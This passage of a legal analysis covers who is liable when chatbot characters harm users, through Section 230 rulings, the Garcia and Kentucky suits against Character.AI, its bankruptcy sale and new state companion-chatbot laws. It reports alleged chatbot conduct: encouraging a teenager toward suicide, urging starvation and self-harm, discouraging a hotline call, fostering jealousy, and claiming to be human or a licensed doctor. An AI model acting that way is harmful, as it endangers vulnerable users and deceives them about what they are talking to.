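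Kentucky's argument is also broader than it needs to be. Under the Roommates.com test, the company must have contributed to what made the content unlawful. General control over its software isn't enough, since every website has that. If Amira types a lie about Bellini and asks Nonna Pia to repeat it, the lie still comes from Amira even though the model produces the reply. And the argument doesn't cover greetings, because the model doesn't write them. Kentucky would do better to go through particular conversations and show which harmful lines the model added.

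Baran and colleagues also think Seeborg could have refused the defence in Bouck by finding that Meta had contributed materially to the advertisements, without calling it the creator. The distinction matters for Kentucky because someone who helps another person break the law is usually liable only if they knew about it, whereas the person who breaks it may be liable without knowing. If courts treat a company as the author of its characters' replies, plaintiffs may not have to prove that it knew what a particular character was saying.

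Some of the opposition is about consequences. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (2024) predicts that courts will deny protection to AI systems that contribute materially to content, and warns that the added legal risk will slow their growth. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that courts "have and will continue to extend" the protection as far as possible. The March ruling in Bouck is evidence against his prediction, but one district judge's decision doesn't settle the question. The worry about growth is reasonable, but a company without Section 230 protection isn't automatically liable. Bellini would still have to prove defamation.

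A recent ruling supports Kentucky's design argument. According to the State AG Report, a state court in Scott County rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence in a suit by the same attorney general over features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. The case against Character.AI is in Franklin County, where the judge doesn't have to follow that decision. Suddeth is less favourable to Kentucky. The advisers there also said they were suing over Meta's own statements about safety, but Seeborg held that Section 230 barred those claims.

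### Rulings on chatbots

The best-known cases don't support the claim in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Bouck was about an advertising tool. Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother's suit over her son's death, did involve a character, and in May 2025 the judge let most of it proceed, but apparently without ruling on Section 230.

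Character.AI doesn't seem to have relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, goes through the ruling claim by claim and mentions no such argument. The company relied on the First Amendment, particularly users' right to receive what the characters say. Goldman thinks this let the company avoid saying who was speaking. That choice makes sense, because a company that calls the replies its own protected speech will struggle to argue later that someone else provided them. Character.AI may have been saving Section 230 for a later stage, but the parties settled, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

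Google also left Section 230 out of its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots made 22 false statements about him, including accusations of sexual assault. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge's opinion, lists Google's three arguments: Starbuck hadn't shown that he was damaged, that anyone else received the statements, or that Google knew they were false or was reckless about it. Google assumed for the motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google may still raise Section 230, but its good lawyers left out a defence that could have ended the suit, which suggests that they thought it was weak.

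| Date | Case | Source of the disputed content | What happened on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT | OpenAI won under defamation law |
| 21 May 2025 | Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot character | No reported ruling on it |
| 24 March 2026 | Bouck v. Meta | Scammers and Meta's AI tools | Judge refused the defence at that stage |
| 24 March 2026 | Suddeth v. Meta | Scammers | Judge accepted it for most claims |
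| 11 June 2026 | Bouck v. Meta | Scammers and Meta's AI tools | Judge dismissed the case under securities law |
| 17 July 2026 | Daigneau v. Meta and Irving v. Meta | Scammers and Meta's advertising tools | Judge followed the June dismissal |
| 24 July 2026 | Starbuck v. Google | Google's chatbots | Google didn't use it in its motion |

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still called the law's application to new generative products "an issue of first impression", one courts have yet to decide. The firm advises companies to keep hosting separate from generating and to label AI-generated text. It also cites a 2024 decision that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. Screening Tom's greeting with an AI filter should therefore not weaken a company's claim to protection.

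Also in August, the Ninth Circuit made the defence less valuable by holding that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that about 2,400 suits over social media addiction can now go ahead, although the court didn't decide how Section 230 applies to them. Critics such as Masnick and Beadon, in the running commentary *section 230*, see the law's main benefit as ending bad cases early. A company that loses the argument at the start may now have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers it, which could push a small companion service to settle a case it would have won.

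### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to clarify that AI companies have no immunity from civil or criminal liability for content their systems generate. Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it. That version lapsed when the two-year Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill is only a weak sign that existing law already protects generated text. A defendant might argue that the bill would otherwise have been unnecessary, but legislators often propose bills to remove doubt, and one senator's objection is little evidence of what the rest of Congress thought.

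If Congress passed a similar bill now, Bellini could sue over anything the model made up about him, no matter who wrote Nonna Pia. The company would still be protected from suits over Tom's greeting, as long as no AI had generated it. Hawley has continued to call for a full repeal of Section 230, which would expose the company to suits over the greeting too, and Meta to suits over lies that users post about their neighbours on Facebook.

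## What have the lawsuits over chatbot characters established?

Courts have decided very little so far about who has to pay when a chatbot character harms someone. The suit that went furthest, Garcia v. Character Technologies, led to an important ruling in May 2025 and then settled, so no jury heard the evidence. Most of the other suits still consist of allegations. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI and is the defendant in several of them, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, making it harder to collect from.

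### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the family's account in her *Order* (2025) on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so what follows is Garcia's account, which no court has tested.

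Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked to characters playing a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to ones from Game of Thrones, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a single day without her. He left the school basketball team and spent more time alone in his bedroom. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

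The Daenerys character once asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain the "romantic or sexual interests" of other women. xAI wrote this kind of jealousy into Ani's instructions. It isn't publicly known whether someone wrote Daenerys's jealousy into her definition or the model generated it.

In February 2024 Sewell's parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character he would come home to her. The chatbot answered, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." When he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, it encouraged him to. He died by suicide moments later.

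The last messages don't mention death, and the model may only have been continuing a story about a queen and her lover. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by one of the groups representing the family, also cites earlier conversations. It alleges that Sewell had talked about suicide in them, and that the app lacked meaningful safeguards and kept returning to the subject. The company's motion to dismiss relied on legal arguments, mainly about free speech. Outside court, the company has said that it prominently tells users its characters aren't real people.

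The order doesn't identify who wrote the Daenerys character. Conway noted that the app had "default" characters and "custom" ones made by users. Eric Goldman's blog describes Daenerys as Sewell's own customised version, but the only customising Conway mentions is of Sewell's personas for himself, Daenero and Jaeden, which affected how the characters treated him. Another user most likely wrote Daenerys, since the company has said that users generate all its characters. However, Kentucky disputes that general statement, and it doesn't prove who wrote Daenerys.

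The user's part was much clearer in March 2025, when characters imitating Sewell himself appeared on the service. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had removed them for breaking its terms and was adding to a blocklist meant to stop users from creating "this type of Character". It also said that users create hundreds of thousands of characters every day. Whoever made the Sewell characters chose to imitate a dead boy, and changing the model would not make that person less responsible for the choice. The company's part was running a service that let the characters go live.

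### The app as a product

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care. Courts have usually not applied this law to words and ideas, so someone who follows bad advice in a book normally can't sue the publisher under it. Conway had to decide whether an app that produces conversation was more like a book or a physical product.

She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, lists the alleged design defects: the company programmed characters to use human mannerisms, did not confirm users' ages, and gave users no way to exclude indecent content or report problems.

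Conway wrote that the "harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects", in response to the objection that conversations, rather than a missing menu option, hurt Sewell.

In a design claim, it matters much less who wrote the character. Suppose a 13-year-old named Leo stays up every night talking to Nonna Pia, the retired cook, on an app that never checked his age and has no button for reporting a problem. Those faults are the same whether the company's staff or Tom wrote her. Tom couldn't have added an age check, and the dots that make a character seem to be typing also come with the app. Leo's parents could therefore bring the same design claim over either version of Nonna Pia without having to find Tom.

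The character's author matters more if the parents complain about something Nonna Pia said. If Tom had written that she begs people never to leave her, the plea would be an expression within the app, and Conway's product ruling wouldn't cover it. The human mannerisms fall somewhere in between, because a character may say "Uhm" either because the model learned to or because its author put the word in the sample dialogue.

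Conway's sentence about what made the interactions possible also sets a standard that is easy to meet, since almost any feature that lets a child into the app makes a harmful conversation possible. At a trial, the company could have argued that one unusual character definition, and not the missing age check, led to Sewell's death, and who wrote Daenerys would then have mattered again. The order leaves that question open mostly because it came so early in the case. Conway did accept, for the purposes of the motion, Garcia's allegation that custom characters "rely primarily" on the company's programming and training data.

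Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, thinks the distinction is nonsensical. In his view, product liability law covers physical goods and never online content. He also argues that an app's design is part of what its developer expresses, and that you can't describe a defect in a chatbot without describing its output. Finally, he argues that the government can't force websites to check ages, so an app can't be defective for not checking.

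His objection has some merit for mannerisms but is weaker for a reporting button, which works the same way whatever the characters say. The argument about age checks became much weaker a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. That decision rules out the claim that mandatory age checks are always unconstitutional, though it doesn't settle what a state may require of a chatbot service.

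Conway also let the other claims continue, except the one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, which she dismissed because Garcia hadn't properly alleged outrageous conduct. The negligence claim could proceed because the company, by releasing the app, had allegedly "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that it was in a position to control. So could the failure-to-warn claim, in which Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if the company had warned her of the dangers.

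Authorship could have mattered most to the claim of deceptive business practices. Garcia relied on characters that insisted they were real people and on labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". If users had typed those labels, the company could say that it hadn't itself deceived anyone. Goldman thinks they are closer to gameplay than to marketing. But Garcia alleged that the company had developed, distributed and promoted these characters, and Conway had to accept that allegation for the time being.

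### Free speech

The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of government, including the courts, to punish speech. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, the company's motion argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a win for Garcia would violate users' right to receive what the characters say.

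Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller in an older case who was allowed to challenge a sales ban on behalf of the young men it covered. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought they hadn't explained how the two were alike.

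Goldman calls this part of the ruling clearly wrong, because speech means stringing words together. He would have understood a dispute over who was speaking. The free speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The group urged her to allow an immediate appeal, arguing that expression made with AI deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool.

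Conway declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech, and she could have revisited the question once both sides had produced evidence. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law overstate the ruling when they say she concluded that the output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

I think Goldman is probably right that the replies are speech of some sort. That wouldn't have ended the case, since people can be liable for what they say, as in fraud or defamation, and some of Garcia's complaints weren't about speech. The argument about intent also applies differently to different parts of a character. A person has plainly chosen the words of Nonna Pia's greeting, whether Tom or the company's staff write it, but it is harder to find anyone who chose the words of a reply that the model generated.

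### Google and the founders

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google had never written a character or run the app, so the claim against it tests how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs the service.

Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google helped fit its technology into Character.AI and supplied the computing power to run it. The second was that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. This theory requires actual knowledge, so it isn't enough that Google should have known. Conway thought internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, could support the conclusion that Google knew.

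Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed. It said the two companies were "entirely separate" and denied having built, designed or run any part of the app.

Conway's order is too narrow to support Goldman's fear that anyone who supplies a language model could be liable for whatever other companies build with it. Conway relied on Google's unusually close relationship with Character.AI. Google had fitted its services to Character.AI's needs, and in August 2024 it paid for a licence to the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. A supplier that sells the same access to every customer would have a much better defence. But Goldman makes a fair point about the evidence, because Google hadn't yet had a chance to show what it did about the dangers its researchers had identified.

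The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they didn't live or work there. Conway turned them down for the moment and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that the company was merely an extension of its founders.

### The settlement

None of these questions went to trial. In January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia, Character Technologies, Google and the founders had agreed in principle to settle. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled at the same time. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes Garcia's settlement as mediated, meaning a neutral person helped the two sides reach it. The terms are not public.

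The Texas case had followed hers closely. In December 2024, two parents sued the same defendants on behalf of their children (*Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, 2024).

A settlement is weak evidence of who was right. Companies often pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and families often accept because a trial could take years and they might lose. Conway's order is still useful to other plaintiffs, but it is one trial judge's decision on a preliminary motion. No appeals court reviewed it, and other judges are free to disagree.

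### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. A state can sue on behalf of its residents, so it doesn't need to prove that the app caused a particular death. The attorney general calls Character.AI "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product", much as Garcia did. He alleges that the company promised parents safety while its characters exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm. He also alleges that teenagers barred from open-ended chat could still use a feature called Stories to set up scenes, some romantic or violent, between characters.

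He emphasizes what the founders knew. They had worked on LaMDA at Google, which decided not to release it. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worried about products that "can say anything", and that he planned to "launch as fast as we can". He had said elsewhere that the fun part was to put something out and "let people use it however they want". The state argues that these remarks show recklessness, but they also describe fairly accurately how a service built on user-created characters works, and many harmless products started the same way. The stronger evidence of recklessness is that the founders had seen Google hold back similar technology over safety.

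In October, the state made public some passages that it had previously blacked out. Following a Reuters report, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025. According to the lawsuit, one chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves, and another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In a third case, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge.

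The email is probably the most useful of the three to the state, because it shows that somebody told the company. The quotations don't show what led up to the replies. The lawsuit says that some of the users involved were children, but it doesn't give these users' ages. Oberoi's article doesn't say who wrote the characters. If one user had created a bully and another had chosen to talk to it, an insult would be expected, but advice to starve would still be dangerous. Oberoi tried to get similar replies in October 2026 and couldn't, but one person's attempt more than a year later is weak evidence that the company had fixed the problem.

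Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism reporters found characters whose whole theme was suicide. Many were described as skilled in "suicide prevention", but they romanticised suicide in conversation, and one discouraged the reporter from contacting a hotline. Somebody had chosen each character's theme, but the service accepted 13-year-olds, and the company could have searched its own catalogue for the word "suicide" just as the reporters did.

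Character.AI has defended itself mainly by pointing to changes it has made. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that when the company announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, it called the measures "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than its peers'. In 2026 it also announced stronger monitoring of conversations and better ways to direct users to mental health support. No ruling on Kentucky's claims has been reported.

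### Pennsylvania and the doctor

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor. The little that is known comes from *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny about a notice in which other states mentioned the case. It reports neither a reply from the company to the board nor an outcome.

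The case begins with a professional licence. A medical board exists to stop people from practising without one, but a character can't hold or lose a licence, so the board has to connect the false claim to a person or a company. If a user typed "licensed physician" into the character's description, the company will presumably argue that the user made the claim and that it tells everyone in its notices that the characters are fictional. If the model generated the claim when a patient asked, the company can't attribute it to a user and has only the notices as a defence.

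Such notices may be enough for a pirate captain character but are less convincing for a doctor character, because people worried about a symptom may rely on the answer anyway, and a claim to hold a licence directly contradicts the notice.

### Suits over companies' own characters

Cases over company-designed characters are no further along than those over user-created ones, even though nobody can argue that a user wrote the character. Snapchat's My AI, which Snap pinned above its users' friends, has led to two government actions, and neither is known to have produced a ruling on the chatbot.

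On 16 January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that Snap's chatbot, My AI, posed risks and harms to young users. The commission didn't publish the complaint, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. Snap replied that the complaint rested on inaccuracies, identified no tangible harm and raised serious First Amendment problems. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chairman a few days later, also opposed the referral. The Justice Department isn't known to have sued.

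Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025. Most of its case is about Snapchat's wider design, including features that allegedly keep children hooked and help drug dealers reach them. The state also alleges that Snap released My AI without adequate testing, and it cites the kind of advice about alcohol and sex that test accounts had received. At the time of the referral, Snap said that My AI had had rigorous safety and privacy processes since its launch. Utah's claim about testing is a design claim like Garcia's, and it would be much the same if a user had written My AI's personality.

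Nobody appears to have sued Meta over Big sis Billie or the death of Thongbue Wongbandue. Wongbandue's family could partly follow Garcia's suit, complaining about the AI notice that scrolled off the screen, the check mark beside Billie's picture, and the lack of anything to stop the chatbot from claiming to be real. Meta couldn't argue that a user created Billie. The family would have difficulty proving causation, since he died after a fall on the way to meet Billie, and Meta would call the fall an accident. New Jersey usually gives families two years to sue over a wrongful death, so they would have until late March 2027. The ruling against Meta in New Mexico covers its chatbots only in passing and doesn't concern Billie.

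These numbers don't show that user-created characters are more dangerous. Character.AI has had a huge audience, including many teenagers who talked to its characters for hours, and lawyers tend to bring cases where other lawyers have already made progress.

General assistants have also led to lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, and Google faces a similar suit over Gemini. OpenAI and Google deny responsibility.

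### What bankruptcy does to the claims

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt, and The News International reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company blamed high development costs and potential legal liabilities. Several families had sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

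Character Technologies filed under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family seeking damages has to submit a claim in the bankruptcy and wait with other creditors, such as the landlord and suppliers. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, and the other creditors share what remains. A family that settled before October but hadn't yet received its money would probably have to wait with those creditors too. It isn't publicly known whether the company had paid Garcia.

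State enforcement is partly exempt from the pause. Kentucky can generally continue a case to protect the public, and a judge can set a penalty or order the company to change its service. But the state can't collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy. The pause also doesn't normally cover defendants who aren't bankrupt, such as Google or the founders. This makes Conway's ruling on Google more valuable to future plaintiffs than it looked in 2025, because Google can pay.

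The sale makes it harder for people with claims to recover money. In the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms generally gets the app without the debts for past harm, so people who were harmed can claim only against the money from the sale. The buyer is still responsible for what it does after the sale. If Nonna Pia were on Character.AI and hurt someone in February 2027, the new owner would be running her, even though Tom wrote her and the old company trained her model.

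Two buyers have won parts of Character.AI. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Disney does not get the app or the chat histories. The cash from both bids totals $44.7 million, less than the company's reported debt before counting any new damages claims.

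### What the states asked of a buyer

An order against Character Technologies would achieve little once another company ran the app, so the states focused on the terms of the sale. Several states had been investigating since Garcia sued, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had tried to negotiate changes with the company before it went bankrupt but "could not reach agreement", according to their notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny.

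That notice came from 40 attorneys general on 14 October, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They wanted a buyer to check ages by some means other than a typed birth date, restrict open-ended chat for minors and add safeguards for users in crisis. They also wanted the buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, stop misleading people about whether characters are human, and train models on chats only as users had agreed. All users, they said, should have a chance to delete their data before any sale.

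As reported, none of these conditions depends on who wrote a character. A buyer would have to remove a fake doctor whether a user or the buyer itself had created it. The states also noted that the company's restrictions on teenagers were voluntary, so a new owner could drop them.

By late November, the dispute was mostly about private conversations. About 2.1 million of the 21 million accounts for sale belonged to people who had given an age under 18. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, saying the proposed terms neither required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy nor barred it from reselling the chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). They asked the court to reject those terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

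The states were also suspicious of the buyer. Delaware had registered Smirks and Pangs only a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, because disclosure could reveal its investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete. The News International has since named the backer as Octave Fund I, an investment fund. The states' complaint seems reasonable even if the reason for secrecy was genuine, because it is hard to hold the owner of a chatbot service to account without knowing who the owner is.

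The two sides also read the privacy policy differently. The states quote its statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny argues that the policy never promised not to transfer data, and that the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman only if it made such a promise. A user who had told a "therapist" character about an eating disorder would probably not have noticed the distinction between selling data and transferring it.

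The company announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. It denied selling data to a data buyer, and said that chats were moving with the platform so that users could keep their accounts and characters. It also said that no accounts or data from under-18s would go to Smirks and Pangs, which would meet one of the states' main demands. However, the states had warned in October that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults, since it had relied for years on the ages people typed in. Those accounts would presumably go to the buyer with the rest.

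Both sales still need Judge Brendan Shannon's approval at the December hearing. If he approves, the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

### Rulings, settlements and allegations

| Case | Character's author | Main claim | Court ruling | Settled or pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Not established; probably a user | Defective design, negligence and deceptive practices led to a boy's death | All but one claim could proceed; no finding on the facts | Settled; terms not public |
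| Texas families v. Character Technologies | Not established | Defective design, negligence and deceptive practices | No finding on the facts | Settled; terms not public |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Both the company and users, the state alleges | Unsafe product and unfair practices | None reported | Pending; allegations only |
| Pennsylvania medical board's action | Not reported | A character claimed to be a licensed doctor | None reported | No outcome reported; allegation only |
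| FTC referral over My AI | Snap | Risks and harms to young users | None | No Justice Department suit known |
| Utah v. Snap | Snap | Inadequate testing of My AI, among wider claims | None reported on My AI | No outcome reported; allegations only |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Both Meta and users | Deceptive practices and public nuisance, mostly about social media | Meta must stop romantic chatbot interactions with under-18s in the state | Meta has said it will appeal |

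## Which laws and regulators treat the two kinds of character differently?

American states have started to write laws for companion chatbots, and these put much the same duties on a company whether its staff or a user wrote the character. The UK's Online Safety Act is stricter about characters that users write and share than about those a company writes. Under European Union law, who wrote the character matters for some purposes but not others. Much of this law is new or hasn't taken effect yet, so courts have had little chance to interpret it.

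### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to keep up a relationship over several conversations.

The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in the state. Tom wrote a version of the retired cook Nonna Pia and shared it on a company's service, but he doesn't make the platform available, so the company is the operator for his version as well as its own.

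An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to keep its chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and can seek their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

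Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, it was one of 13 bills on children's online safety that he signed that day, and OpenAI supported it. Its official name is "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the enacted text. From July 2027, an operator that lets children use its companions must switch off push notifications and long-term memory by default, and limit a child to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often.

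Under the legal text, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher describes a slightly stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the main safety rules can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. The penalty could therefore depend on who wrote the character. If the company's staff wrote a romantic line into a character meant for teenagers, the violation looks intentional. If a user wrote the line and the company's filter missed it, a prosecutor could probably prove only negligence. A company might pay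 three times as much when the character is its own, although its duty is the same in both cases.

Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot. A service like Character.AI could not do this if every character counted as a separate chatbot. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other trade groups objected to an earlier version of the bill partly because it required a detailed assessment for each chatbot.

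The enacted law allows one assessment for "a comparable set" of chatbots but doesn't define "comparable". Characters that share a model and filters seem like a natural set, which would put the staff's Nonna Pia and Tom's in the same assessment. A jealous girlfriend character might belong in a different set because of how she behaves, regardless of who wrote her.

SB 1119 also deletes the part of SB 243 that covers users the operator knows are minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement rules start on 1 July. The text therefore appears to leave children with neither set of protections for six months, perhaps by accident.

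### New York

New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025. The definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* don't mention the author of a character. The operator is anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026) also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

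The word "designed" could make authorship matter. The law defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" and exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. Suppose someone uses a general assistant's customising tool to write a girlfriend character, as people did in OpenAI's store in 2024. The assistant's maker could argue that it designed a tool for work and that the user designed the relationship. California's definition leaves less room for this argument because it depends on what the chatbot can do.

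The argument wouldn't help Replika or Character.AI, which people use mainly for company. From January 2027 it also won't help much where children are concerned. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026 with a dozen definitions of "unsafe AI companion features". The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026).

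The first unsafe feature is generating output that suggests the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. Almost any chatbot character does this, no matter who wrote it. Nonna Pia does it when she complains about her knees, and so does the cartoon dog that gives affirmations. Another unsafe feature is output implying a personal relationship with the user. Big sis Billie's greeting, "your older sister and confidante", would seem to break that rule, and Meta wrote it rather than leaving it to the model.

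An operator must establish that a person is an adult before offering them these features, and it can't rely on a typed birth date to do so. The attorney general can seek damages and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't give children or their parents a right to sue.

The New York law does contain a rule that seems made for services with user-created characters, although it applies to all operators. A company can't use a contract to shift its liability to someone in exchange for access to its product. If New York penalised a company because Tom's character Nonna Pia had told a 12-year-old that she was alive, the company couldn't use an indemnity clause like Character.AI's to make Tom pay the penalty.

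### Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), usually called SB 5, includes rules on companions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of these protect adults, including one that requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when the user asks whether it is. Thongbue Wongbandue did roughly that when he repeatedly asked Billie whether she was real. The law wouldn't have covered him because he lived in New Jersey, but it would cover an adult who had the same conversation in Connecticut.

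The operator must also provide a notice if a reasonable person would think the companion was human. The notice can stay on the screen throughout the conversation, or appear at the start of the day's first conversation and then every three hours. The second option is weaker because a notice that appears once can scroll out of sight within a few messages, as Billie's did.

If the operator has reason to believe a user is under 18, the notice must appear hourly unless it is permanent. The operator must also have measures to prevent romantic or sexual interaction with these users and to stop a companion from acting lonely or abandoned when they try to leave. Only the attorney general can enforce all these requirements.

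Connecticut's law gives companies the clearest opening to argue that authorship matters. It exempts anyone who provides an AI model or system to another "individual or entity", to the extent that the provider "does not solely determine the specific use case, user interface or deployment context". A company could argue that the exemption covers Nonna Pia because it provided its system to Tom, an individual, and he chose the use case when he made her a gossiping cook. It couldn't make that argument about a character its own staff had written.

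This is probably a bad argument. The exemption seems meant for firms that license models to other companies and have no control over the finished app. A companion platform does have control, since it designs the app in which other people meet Tom's character and decides who can use it. If a user's contribution were enough for the exemption, Replika would also be exempt, because each user chooses their companion's traits. The legislature probably did not intend a companion law to leave out the best-known companions. But the wording is loose enough that a company may try the argument.

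Other states have passed similar laws. Washington and Georgia use the same intervals for notices, and Oregon uses a similar test for when a company should realise that a user is a child, according to *SB 5 in Five*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

### Whether a user can be an operator

SB 243 applies to whoever makes a platform available, but the later laws are less precise about whom they cover. SB 1119 defines an operator as "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". Tom arguably did that when he made Nonna Pia public. New York's new law covers any individual who "provides" a companion, and Connecticut's covers any individual who provides or operates one.

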